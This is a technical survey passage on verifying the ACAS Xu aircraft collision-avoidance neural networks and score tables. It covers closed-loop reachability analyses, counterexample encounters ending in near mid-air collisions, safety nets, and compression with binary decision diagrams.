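Proofs about the network do not by themselves show that aircraft will not collide. Each of the ten properties that Reluplex checked concerns a single run of a single network. An encounter can last more than a minute, and a network runs every second. Every turn changes the distance and angles that the next run receives, and every advisory becomes the "previous advisory" that selects the next network. Genin, Papusha and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main challenges in verifying such a system in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*.

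When an intruder is straight ahead, a strong left turn and a strong right turn are both reasonable, and a property that only forbids "clear of conflict" (COC) allows either. If the network advises left one second and right the next, the ownship stays on its collision course even though every advisory satisfies the property. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore call the ten properties sanity checks, which do not guarantee safety over time.

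### The closed loop

A closed-loop analysis follows the network and the aircraft together. In the model that Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, use, each aircraft has a position (x, y), a constant speed v and a heading φ, and moves according to

dx/dt = v cos φ, dy/dt = v sin φ, dφ/dt = u,

where u is the turn rate. The intruder never turns, so its u is always 0. The ownship's u is the turn rate of the current advisory, with 0 for COC. Each cycle takes one second:

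1. The system calculates the distance and the two angles from the positions and headings.
2. The previous advisory and τ, the time to loss of vertical separation, determine which network runs.
3. The advisory with the lowest score sets the turn rate.
4. The aircraft move for one second, and the cycle starts again.

An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the networks' range. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and τ is zero. The system is safe if no path leads from a starting state to an unsafe one. When both aircraft fly at the same altitude, τ is always zero, so only five of the 45 networks run.

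### Following the aircraft forwards

Forward reachability starts from a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later. It repeats this step, and if no set touches the unsafe region, no encounter that begins in the starting set can end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) applied this method to the five same-altitude networks. They fixed the ownship's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, and assumed that the ownship first detects the intruder at 8,000 feet. They divided the possible first positions into 629 arcs and the possible headings into 316 ranges, which produced 198,764 starting boxes. For each box, one program bounded the motion of the aircraft and ReluVal bounded the network's scores. If several advisories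 were possible, they followed all of them. When they could not prove a box safe, they cut it into eight and tried again, up to twice.

After about 12 days, the analysis had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The rest are undecided, because the computed sets also contain states that the aircraft cannot reach. The share proved safe was lowest, at about 75%, when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right.

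The short detection range also makes a complete proof impossible. Two aircraft flying head-on toward each other are about six seconds from meeting when they are 8,000 feet apart, and in this model a new advisory takes effect one second after the measurement. Even if the network advises a strong turn at once, the ownship moves only about 490 feet sideways before they meet, so the encounter is still an NMAC.

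Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier analysed HCAS and VCAS, their simplified horizontal and vertical systems. They divided the input range into cells and used ReluVal to list every advisory that a network could give anywhere in each cell. For each advisory, they calculated where the aircraft could be a second later and marked every cell that overlapped that region. They repeated this until they marked an NMAC cell or the set of marked cells stopped changing. If the set stops changing and contains no NMAC cell, the system is safe for all future time, because every further step marks the same cells.

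| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| ReluVal queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Time for the queries | 5.5 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |
| Intruder | flies level | flies straight at 185 feet per second |
| Ownship | accelerates at a fixed rate for each climb or descent advisory | flies at 200 feet per second and turns at a fixed rate for each advisory |
| Separation proved when τ reaches 0 | 390 feet vertically | 1,046 feet horizontally |

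Both systems passed under these assumptions. The VCAS proof still held when the pilot's acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. The HCAS proof failed when the turn rates could vary even slightly. To allow a variation of 0.2 degrees per second, Julian and Kochenderfer had to train new networks that alert more often.

The proofs also failed under other realistic conditions. With a three-second pilot delay, VCAS could reach many NMACs because it kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an older instruction. A rule against repeated reversals fixed this. With position errors of 5%, many HCAS cells allowed both strong left and strong right advisories, so the analysis could not exclude endless reversals. The method also failed when the intruder was as fast as the ownship. In all these cases, the NMAC may exist only in the overestimated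 sets, so a failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe.

Clavière and colleagues object that this analysis is not totally sound because it checks the aircraft's positions only once a second. For HCAS, the margin is large enough to make up for the gaps between checks. The aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second, so if they are at least 1,046 feet apart at two successive checks, they cannot come closer than about 850 feet in between.

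### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran wanted to cover the whole range of speeds and angles for which the ACAS Xu networks were trained. They worked backwards from collisions and avoided reasoning about ReLUs by rounding the state before each network run, a technique called state quantisation. All states that round to the same grid point get the same advisory, so one run of the network covers them all. In the coarsest version, they rounded positions to a 500-foot grid, headings to 1.5 degrees and speeds to 100 feet per second.

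The search goes as follows:

1. Take a small set of unsafe states and assume that a particular advisory, such as weak right, was in force during the last second.
2. Run the equations of motion backwards for one second at that turn rate. This gives the exact set of earlier states.
3. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the corresponding network on every grid point that matches these earlier states. Keep only the states where it advises weak right.
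4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the collision cannot happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of them, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC.

The first attempt had 1,267,200 sets of unsafe states to check: 4 positions × 11 ownship speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 cases for altitude (constant or changing).

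An encounter found this way is a failure of the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay was safe, they could halve the grid spacing and search again.

The analysis makes assumptions that favour the networks. It assumes that the sensors are perfect, the ownship obeys every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. It also ignores any NMAC that begins and ends between two one-second checks. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

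On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the replays with the original networks also ended in near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail. Speeds are in feet per second.

| | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 1,113 | The network advised a right turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the aircraft still met. |
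| B | 114 | 1,100 | The network turned the ownship back into the intruder's path. |
| C | 964 | 1,198 | The network kept turning right until vertical separation was lost. |
| D | 111 | 390 | The network switched from weak left to strong right 17 seconds before the end. |

Encounter C only just counts. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, and the limit is 500.

Bak and Tran proved safety for ownships flying at 1,000 feet per second or more. The proof took about 32 minutes, but it applies only to the rounded system. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer object that such an analysis concerns a surrogate for the real controller. An aircraft could carry the rounded version instead, and Bak and Tran suggest that this might appeal to certifiers, although it would perform slightly worse.

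A proof that took 61 seconds also showed that the rounded ACAS Xu networks are safe at the two fixed speeds used for HCAS. Safety at one pair of speeds is therefore weak evidence of safety at others.

Random simulation would have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million same-altitude encounters, and about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in an NMAC. The slowest intruder in any of these NMACs flew at 928 feet per second, so none resembled encounter D. In another 150 million encounters with changing altitude, they found only about seven NMACs.

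### An NMAC caused by the network

In encounter B, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The intruder is behind the ownship and slightly to its left, and their headings differ by 17 degrees. If neither aircraft turned, the intruder would overtake on the right after 62 seconds, about 4,260 feet away.

The table shows selected moments from Bak and Tran's trace. The last column shows how close the aircraft would have come if the ownship had stopped turning at that moment, calculated from the positions and speeds in the trace.

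| Time (s) | Distance (feet) | Direction of intruder from the ownship's nose | Advisory | Closest approach without further turns (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | 165° left | COC | 4,260 |
| 7 | 54,540 | 166° left | weak right | 4,260 |
| 17 | 44,683 | 179° right | weak right | 2,800 |
| 27 | 34,828 | 163° right | weak right | 1,600 |
| 42 | 19,868 | 139° right | weak right | 500 |
| 54 | 7,604 | 120° right | strong right | 170 |
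| 61 | 254 | 77° right | strong right | – |

For the first seven seconds, the network correctly advised "clear of conflict" (COC). It then advised a weak right turn towards the intruder's path for 47 seconds, and the expected miss distance shrank throughout. If the network had returned to COC after 27 seconds, the aircraft would still have passed 1,600 feet apart. Instead, the ownship turned 88 degrees in total and came within 254 feet of the intruder.

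None of the ten properties forbids any of these advisories. Property 6 comes closest. It requires COC when the intruder is far away, and Reluplex proved it on the same network that gave the first weak right advisory. But it covers only intruders flying in almost exactly the opposite direction to the ownship, and this intruder was flying in roughly the same direction.

The usual measure of success compares the number of NMACs with and without the system over many simulations. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

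### Is the model, the network or the table at fault?

The model of flight is an unlikely explanation, because most of its simplifications make the task easier. The speeds give more reason for doubt, since in encounter B an aircraft flying at 68 knots meets one at 652 knots at the same altitude, which must be rare. But the speeds in encounter D, 66 and 231 knots, are much more ordinary, and all four encounters lie within the range for which the networks were trained.

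In encounter A, the network had enough time to keep the aircraft apart but advised a turn in the wrong direction. By Bak and Tran's own equations, if the ownship had made a steady weak left turn from the moment the network first advised a right turn, the aircraft would have stayed about 2,700 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest instead that the encounter happened because the ownship was slow and the network could not react beyond 60,760 feet, so a longer range might help.

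However, the model takes the advisory directly from the network's scores, whereas ACAS Xu first averages scores over several plausible states and adjusts them with online costs. Such adjustments can matter, as the rule against repeated reversals did for VCAS. The four encounters therefore show that the networks are unsafe on their own, but not what the complete prototype would have done.

It is harder to tell whether the networks approximated the table poorly or the table was wrong, because Bak and Tran did not test the table. The obvious way to find out would be to run it on the four encounters.

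Encounter D suggests a compression error. An intruder directly behind the ownship is both 180 degrees to the left and 180 degrees to the right, but the network receives these angles as opposite ends of its input range, π and −π, and can give them quite different scores. The advisory switched from weak left to strong right exactly when the angle jumped from one end to the other, and Bak and Tran think this probably caused the NMAC. A table can avoid the problem by storing the same scores at both ends.

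The table is not always safe either. Julian and colleagues show a simulated encounter in which the table's advice leads to an NMAC, while the network's advice to turn in a different direction avoids one. Their simulations included sensor noise and more varied flight paths, so the encounter is not evidence that the table would fail under Bak and Tran's ideal conditions.

Bak and Tran limit their claim to the "early prototype" in their title. They did not analyse the system that RTCA and EUROCAE standardised in 2020, so their results do not show whether that system has the same faults.

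### Checking the table-based logic

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had already looked for unsafe advice in the tables of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, which gives only vertical advisories. They worked with the system's developers during its design. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* describes their method, which first determines where each advisory is safe and then checks whether the table's advice stays within those limits.

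Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The slowest response that the rules allow is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity, g/4, until the aircraft reaches that rate. If the ownship's initial vertical speed is v₀, its height after t seconds is

v₀t + (g/8)t²

until it reaches the required rate, and after that its height increases along a straight line. The ownship may climb faster than this but not more slowly, so it is always on or above this path. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below the path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The researchers proved this with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof does not depend on the table, so they could reuse the result for each new version.

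They first checked about 4.5 million head-on situations in a 2014 version of the table. The advisory was unsafe in 44,306 of them, or about 1%. In 11,524 of these, no advisory could have prevented an NMAC, but in the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, extended the check to all 649 billion grid points of the next version. Assuming the pilot reacts after three seconds, they found that the table gave an unsafe advisory at 15 billion points (2.3%) where a safe one existed.

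In one example, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above and 4,000 feet away horizontally is descending at the same rate. If both carried on, they would cross in altitude after 12 seconds and be about 1,000 feet apart vertically by the time they met horizontally. Instead, the ownship follows the table's advisory not to climb and levels off, the intruder descends to its altitude, and an NMAC follows about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the error mainly to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then set out to improve.

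The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because the analysis assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely, while ACAS X can correct its advisory a second later and often would. The analysis also leaves out the online costs and checks only the grid points, not the interpolated scores between them. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, later extended the method to account for subsequent advisories.

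These results concern a different table from the one the ACAS Xu networks approximate, so they cannot show what went wrong in Bak and Tran's encounters. But both tables come from the same kind of optimisation. Such a table can contain dangerous advice, and a network that copied it perfectly would give the same advice.

### Safe regions for networks

The proof about the aircraft's motion also applies to a network if the network only gives advisories that are safe in the current state. A verifier then only has to check single runs of the network against requirements that already account for the motion, which the ten properties do not. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues replaced the curved boundaries of the safe regions with straight ones so that Reluplex could handle them. They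 found thousands of unsafe advisories in networks trained for a made-up collision-avoidance system.

Teuber and colleagues developed a method that can use the curved boundaries directly, and applied it to eight of the nine VCAS networks. For intruders in level flight, they proved that the networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe for unlimited time. Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks are unsafe. In one case, the network reversed a climb advisory to a descent, and an NMAC followed six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples. As in the first study of the ACAS Xa tables, the analysis does not cover COC.

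This is consistent with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VCAS is safe, because the two studies covered different situations. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only situations that can arise when VCAS has been in control from the start, with vertical speeds of up to 2,500 feet per minute. Teuber and colleagues considered every situation in which a collision is still avoidable, however it came about, with vertical speeds of up to 6,000 feet per minute. Their stricter test matters if the system can be switched on late or if a pilot has ignored earlier advice.

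No system can pass every such test. An intruder that is at least as fast and agile as the ownship can chase it into an NMAC, and if two aircraft are already too close, no advisory will help. Aviation rules therefore often set a maximum probability of failure. Clavière and colleagues give the example of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) takes this approach with networks based on VCAS. It assumes that the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards at g/8, accelerate downwards at g/8 or keep its vertical speed. The reliability of the resulting guarantee depends on how accurately this assumption describes the way other pilots fly.

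## Can the table's decisions be reproduced exactly?

Engineers have reproduced the table's advisory exactly at every grid point in two ways. A safety net keeps the neural network but stores the table's entries wherever the network's advisory differs from the table's. A binary decision diagram replaces the network with a compact encoding of the table that preserves every advisory. Neither method preserves the exact scores used to choose the advisories, and ACAS Xu also uses those scores.

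An exact copy of the table would rule out compression as a source of new errors, but it would not prove that aircraft stay apart, because the table itself can contain dangerous advice.

### How a safety net works

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, treat the table as the requirement because it is part of the published standard. They doubt that the ten Reluplex properties are enough for certification, since nothing links them explicitly to that standard. Their method has four steps:

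1. Divide the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values, so that every corner of a box is a grid point.
2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the box. If all of them are on the table's list, leave the box to the network.
4. If not, or if the verifier cannot tell, store the box together with the table's entries for it.

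DeepPoly checks the boxes first because it is fast. It overestimates the range of outputs the network can produce, so it leaves some boxes undecided. Those boxes go to Reluplex and to Planet, another solver that splits cases.

In flight, a check module tests whether the measured state lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the system uses the table's entry, and otherwise it runs the network. Here are two neighbouring boxes with invented numbers, for fixed speeds and one previous advisory.

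| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 8,000 to 9,000 | 7,000 to 8,000 |
| Direction of intruder | 40° to 50° left | 40° to 50° left |
| Relative heading | 90° to 100° right | 90° to 100° right |
| Table's advisories at the eight corners | weak left, strong left | strong left |
| Advisories the network could give | weak left | weak left, strong left |
| Stored in the safety net | no | yes |

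If the intruder is 8,400 feet away, 45 degrees to the left, with a relative heading of 95 degrees to the right, the check module finds no stored box that contains this state, so the network runs and advises weak left. If the distance were 7,700 feet instead, the state would lie in box 2, and the system would return the table's advisory, strong left, instead of the network's.

Box 1 also shows that the network can disagree with the table. The network advises weak left throughout the box, including at corners where the table advises strong left. Damour and colleagues say that their system's outputs are exactly the table's, but this holds only in the 87% of boxes whose corners all have the same advisory. In the other 13%, the network only has to match one of the corners. Those boxes lie along the boundaries between advisories, where an alert begins or a turn becomes stronger.

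### What the first safety net covered

Damour and colleagues built their safety net for τ = 0, an ownship speed of 438 feet per second and an intruder speed of 414. This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for its part, and Reluplex and Planet took 48 to 63 hours for the rest, depending on the network.

Covering every speed would take 36.8 million boxes, or 121 times as many. If the solving time grew in proportion, the slower solvers would need eight to ten months on the same equipment. Damour and colleagues defend the fixed speeds as the worst case "most of the time", because the table's decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. That is a weak basis for a guarantee, because in three of the four near mid-air collisions that Bak and Tran describe, the ownship was flying at 140 feet per second or less.

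One of the new network designs had the same shape as the Reluplex networks, with six hidden layers of 50 nodes. Another had layers that narrowed from 128 nodes to 16. According to Christensen and colleagues, the best two designs gave the table's advisory in 95.4% and 95.8% of states. Errors were more frequent at short range. At ranges above 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict" (COC), which is easy to learn, but below 5,000 feet only 15% are. At very short range, the advisories have almost the same cost, so a small error changes which one is best. The costs also jump from about 0 to 15,000 at these distances, and a small ReLU network tends to smooth out the jump.

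Published figures conflict on how much memory the safety net took. Damour and colleagues store each failed box as two corners of three numbers each, which takes 24 bytes. They report a total of 974 kB for the original Reluplex networks, or roughly 40,600 boxes, and about 4 kB for each of two new designs, or roughly 170 boxes. Christensen and colleagues instead give 162 kB and 39 kB for the two best designs, along with 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks. The 122 MB is puzzling, because a network with six layers of 50 nodes takes up about 53 kB, so 122 MB would hold about 2,300 of them. Boniol and colleagues cite a later thesis that gives about 65 MB with one table parameter fixed.

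Besides the safety net, Damour and colleagues wrote an assurance case, a structured argument that the evidence supports each claim a regulator would want to see. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) continued this work in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*.

### A safety net for HCAS and VCAS

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published safety nets for all of HCAS and VCAS, with the code to rebuild them. They use a simpler method than Damour and colleagues. Their system first rounds every measured state to the nearest grid point, so only the grid points need checking. They run the network at each grid point and store the table's advisory wherever the network's differs. Because the number of grid points is finite, they can do this without a verifier.

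| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points where the network matches the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is 1,048,576 bytes.) The combined system is correct at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, because a less accurate network just requires more stored entries. Christensen and colleagues argue that this exhaustive check of the grid points also meets several of EASA's objectives for machine-learned components.

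Christensen and colleagues trained the final networks to pick the right advisory without learning the scores. For small networks, this reduced the typical number of stored entries at least tenfold. Damour and colleagues had found that networks trained on the scores did better. Christensen and colleagues think the results differ because the earlier study tried advisory-only training on a single design, one meant for learning scores. In their own tests, networks using ReLU needed fewer stored entries than those using two smoother alternatives, LeakyReLU and GELU. Three to five hidden layers worked best, and more than about 100 nodes per layer brought little benefit.

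HCAS has the better average, but the typical VCAS network made far fewer errors than the typical HCAS network, so a few poor networks probably account for much of the VCAS total. Christensen and colleagues suspect that HCAS networks have trouble where an angle jumps from 180 degrees to −180. Bak and Tran attributed one of the near mid-air collisions they found to the same jump. Giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle would remove the jump, but nobody has yet tried this on the safety nets.

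The reduction in size is less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs. Their HCAS total is almost a thousand times smaller than that, but HCAS is a much simpler system, and its own score table takes up only 40.6 MB. The safety net also discards the scores, so the fair comparison is with a plain list of advisories. At one byte per grid point, the list would take up 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both lists would be smaller than the corresponding safety net and just as exact.

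Much of the excess comes from the storage format, which uses about 280 bytes for each VCAS entry. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a format with 17 bytes per entry would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. But the VCAS list could also be reduced, to 17.4 MiB, because four bits are enough to distinguish nine advisories.

A network might be more useful in a larger system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu, on a grid as fine as that of HCAS, would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. If the networks still failed on 0.35% of states and each stored entry took 21 bytes, 40 networks would need about 3.5 GB of stored entries, which would defeat the purpose of using networks to save memory. But the ACAS Xu tables that Boniol and colleagues used are much coarser, with about 9 million states for each combination of τ and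 previous advisory. At the same failure rate, the entries for all of those tables would take only about 33 MB. Either figure could be far off, because the full system's logic is more complicated and the networks might fail more often.

### Between the grid points

A guarantee at the grid points doesn't ensure that the nearest grid point gives the right advice for the actual state. The HCAS grid has distances of 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet, and its angles are 9 degrees apart. If an intruder is 44,000 feet away, the distance the system uses is off by 4,000 feet. The direction can be off by 4.5 degrees, which is about 3,500 feet sideways at that range.

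The original table has this problem too, and sources differ on how ACAS Xu handles it. Julian and colleagues say the system takes the nearest grid point. Christensen and colleagues say the original implementations interpolate by blending the scores of the surrounding points, and they call their own rounding a deliberate departure. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that the wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions. The table alone therefore does not determine the advisory between grid points, and an exact copy must also reproduce the lookup rule.

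Damour and colleagues use boxes that cover the space between grid points, but within each box they accept the advisory from any corner. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous regions for future work. Rounding does make it easier to analyse whole encounters, as in Bak and Tran's search for collisions.

### Binary decision diagrams

In April 2026, Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables using binary decision diagrams instead of a neural network. A binary decision diagram is a set of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, with any repeated group of questions stored only once.

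They illustrate the idea with a small logical function, which we can turn into a tiny collision-avoidance table. It has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the intruder is ahead, whether it is converging and whether it is close. The system advises a turn if the intruder is close and is also either ahead or converging. The full table has eight entries, and a tree that always asks all three questions has seven places where it asks one. The diagram needs three:

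1. Is the intruder ahead? If so, go to question 3.
2. Is it converging? If not, the advisory is COC.
3. Is it close? If so, turn. If not, the advisory is COC.

Two routes lead to question 3, but the diagram contains it only once. If the question of whether the intruder is close came before the question of whether it is converging, the diagram would need four questions, because "close" would have to appear twice. A "yes" to "close" would settle the decision after "ahead", but not after "not ahead".

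Each ACAS Xu table covers one previous advisory and has 10 values of τ, 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings and 12 speeds for each aircraft, for a total of 89.8 million states. Boniol and colleagues number each variable's grid values in binary, which takes 30 bits in total, and turn each bit into a yes-or-no question.

They number the grid values in Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. In ordinary binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so all three bits change. In Gray code they are 010 and 110. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, and giving them similar codes lets the diagram share more of its questions.

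A program then looks for a better order of the questions. For the table with a previous advisory of strong right, reordering reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The bits for τ ended up last, and Boniol and colleagues infer that τ has limited influence on the advisory. They suggest that splitting the networks by τ, as the ACAS Xu developers did, may not have been the best choice.

Each diagram shows whether one particular advisory is the right one in a given state. Four diagrams cover all five advisories, because the fifth applies whenever the other four do not. Boniol and colleagues combined the diagrams, converted them into C code and compared the program's output with every entry in the table.

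| Previous advisory | Score table | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 944 MB | 2.7 MB |
| Weak left | 944 MB | 1.8 MB |
| Weak right | 944 MB | 1.8 MB |
| Strong left | 944 MB | 2.8 MB |
| Strong right | 944 MB | 2.8 MB |

The five diagrams together take up 11.9 MB, about 400 times less than the tables. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the scores. A list with one byte per advisory would be about ten times smaller than the score table, so the diagrams account for a further factor of 30 to 50.

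The diagrams are also fast. The table below shows the average lookup time, in microseconds, over 10 million random states. The score tables did not fit on the four small boards.

| Computer | Score table | Network | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with Intel Core i7 | 123.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| BeagleBone Green | – | 514.1 | 7.4 |
| BeagleBone X15 | – | 71.6 | 2.9 |
| RISC-V board | – | 278.9 | 5.4 |
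| Kria KR260 | – | 198.9 | 3.1 |

These times are all far below the one second between advisories, but ACAS Xu may need hundreds of lookups in that second. On the slowest board, 500 network evaluations would take about a quarter of a second, and 500 diagram lookups would take less than 4 milliseconds.

For certification, the longest time matters more than the average. On the slowest board, the longest diagram lookup took 5.8 milliseconds, almost 800 times the average. The operating system may have caused this by interrupting the program, since each lookup involves only a limited number of checks. On a programmable chip that ran the diagram directly, every lookup took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds. But a single diagram used over 70% of the chip's main on-chip memory, so the chip could not hold all five.

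### What an advisory without scores cannot do

A decision diagram gives the best advisory for one intruder in one exactly known state, but with several intruders, ACAS Xu has to combine scores. One method Julian and colleagues describe is to add up each advisory's scores over all the intruders. In this invented example, the scores are costs, so the lowest is best.

| Advisory | Intruder 1 | Intruder 2 | Sum |
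|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Weak left | **5** | 25 | 30 |
| Weak right | 6 | 7 | **13** |
| Strong left | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Strong right | 9 | **5** | 14 |

The best advisory is weak left for the first intruder and strong right for the second. The best advisory for both together is weak right, which a system could not identify from those two advisories alone.

Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their diagrams correctly handle encounters with a single intruder. Even that claim needs qualifying, because averaging over plausible states and applying online costs both require scores.

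Storing the costs would require about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Boniol and colleagues suggest saving space by handling the obvious COC regions separately, so that the diagram can give any answer there.

Christensen and colleagues' safety nets have the same limitation, because the networks learned only which advisory is best. Damour and colleagues' networks learned the scores too, but the proofs cover only the advisories, so the averaged scores could still favour the wrong advisory.

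### How well the Reluplex networks match the newer tables

Boniol and colleagues also tested five of the 45 Reluplex networks, one for each previous advisory, against their tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92.3% to 98.5% of states where its advisory is COC (clear of conflict), but in only 57.4% to 70.0% of states where it requires a turn.

Boniol and colleagues present this as a systematic weakness of neural networks, but the networks almost certainly learned from a different table than the five in their 2026 study. Julian and colleagues' table had 120 million states for all previous advisories together and nine values of τ, whereas the five tables have 449 million states and ten values of τ. Katz and colleagues describe a table of over 2 GB, while the five take up 4.7 GB. Boniol and colleagues call theirs the operational tables and cite the 2020 standard, which appeared three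 years after Reluplex.

The 57–70% therefore reflects both the networks' errors in copying their own table and the differences between that table and the newer ones. The copying errors probably contribute less, because Julian and colleagues' large single network reproduced 90–94% of the turning advisories in the table it learned from. They do not give this figure for the 45 smaller networks.

Damour and colleagues' results also indicate that a network of this size can learn newer tables much better than the Reluplex networks happen to match them. By their figures, the original Reluplex networks failed in about 13% of the 304,000 boxes, while retrained networks of the same shape failed in fewer than 0.1%. Even if the safety net for the retrained networks took 162 kB, as Christensen and colleagues report, it would cover only about 2% of the boxes at 24 bytes each.

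The cause of the mismatch makes little difference, though, to someone who wants to rely on the Reluplex proofs. The networks often differ from the newer tables on which way to turn or how hard, so proofs about the networks do not apply to the standardised logic.

### The ten properties on the tables

A decision diagram makes it easy to check a property on a whole table. Boniol and colleagues write the property's region as a second diagram and the required advisory as a third. They then compute the set of states in the region that have a different advisory. If the set is empty, the property holds. Otherwise, any state in it is a counterexample. They confirmed every counterexample against the original tables.

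Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold on all five tables. Property 8 applies only after a weak left advisory, and it holds on that table. This fits Katz and colleagues' finding that the network that violated property 8 also disagreed with its table. The other four properties fail on some tables.

| Property | Fails when the previous advisory was | Result on the networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC, strong left or strong right | holds on all 45 |
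| 2 | COC, strong left or strong right | fails on nearly all those tested |
| 5 | weak right or strong right | holds on the one that Katz and colleagues tested |
| 7 | weak left or weak right | fails on the one tested |

For most of the properties, these failures don't conflict with the earlier proofs, although Boniol and colleagues think they do. Properties 2 and 7 also fail on networks. Katz and colleagues proved property 5 only for a previous advisory of COC, and it also holds on the COC table. Its failures occur after right turns, which Katz and colleagues did not test.

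Property 1 holds on every network and fails on three tables, but this may not be a real conflict. The property limits COC's score, and the diagrams contain no scores. They also cannot show whether COC is the worst advisory, which is needed to test property 2. Boniol and colleagues do not describe what they tested instead. The two properties cover the same encounters and have identical verdicts, which would make sense if both tests checked whether the advisory is COC. That requirement is much stricter than either original property, and a reasonable early turn would violate it.

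The positive verdicts also warrant some caution, because the regions are small and the grid is coarse. If the 39 directions and 39 headings are evenly spaced, they are about 9.5 degrees apart, and property 3's region contains only one direction and one heading. In flight, the system may round a state inside the region to a grid point outside it, so a complete check would have to include those points too.

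Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property, which requires the advisory to be COC if the intruder is directly behind, flying in about the same direction and no faster than the ownship. It holds on all five tables. They use it as an example of a requirement that compares two inputs, and say that network verifiers usually handle only fixed ranges. Reluplex could express this one, since "the intruder's speed is at most the ownship's" is a linear constraint. The diagrams have a clearer advantage with curved relationships, because they can list the grid points that satisfy them.

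### Whether the table or the property should be the reference

When a property fails on the table, either the property or the table could be wrong, and Boniol and colleagues ask which should be treated as correct.

Damour and colleagues use the table as the reference for correct behavior. Regulators have already accepted it as part of a standard, and it specifies a definite output at every grid point, whereas the ten properties cover only a tiny part of the input space. The table is a sound basis for judging a compression method, because the method's task is to copy it.

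However, the table is a poor reference for safety. Jeannin and colleagues found unsafe advice in the ACAS Xa table, and a safety net for that table would have preserved all of it.

In their assurance case, Damour and colleagues allow for the possibility that standardised data are not enough, so they compare their system with the table in simulated encounters. This comparison can reveal where the two behave differently, but not a fault they share.

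The properties may also be wrong. Property 5 concerns an intruder at very short range, where Damour and colleagues found that the advisories have almost equal costs, so it may hardly matter that the table does not always give strong right. Property 7 is harder to dismiss. It forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, but two tables give them after a weak turn. There may be a good reason to strengthen the turn, or the optimiser's model may be wrong.

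Settling that question would take an analysis of the whole encounter that checks whether the aircraft stay apart and counts their unnecessary turns. Neither the table nor the property is enough to settle it. An exact diagram would be useful for this analysis because it is small enough to run quickly, and any collision it led to would be caused by the table rather than the network.

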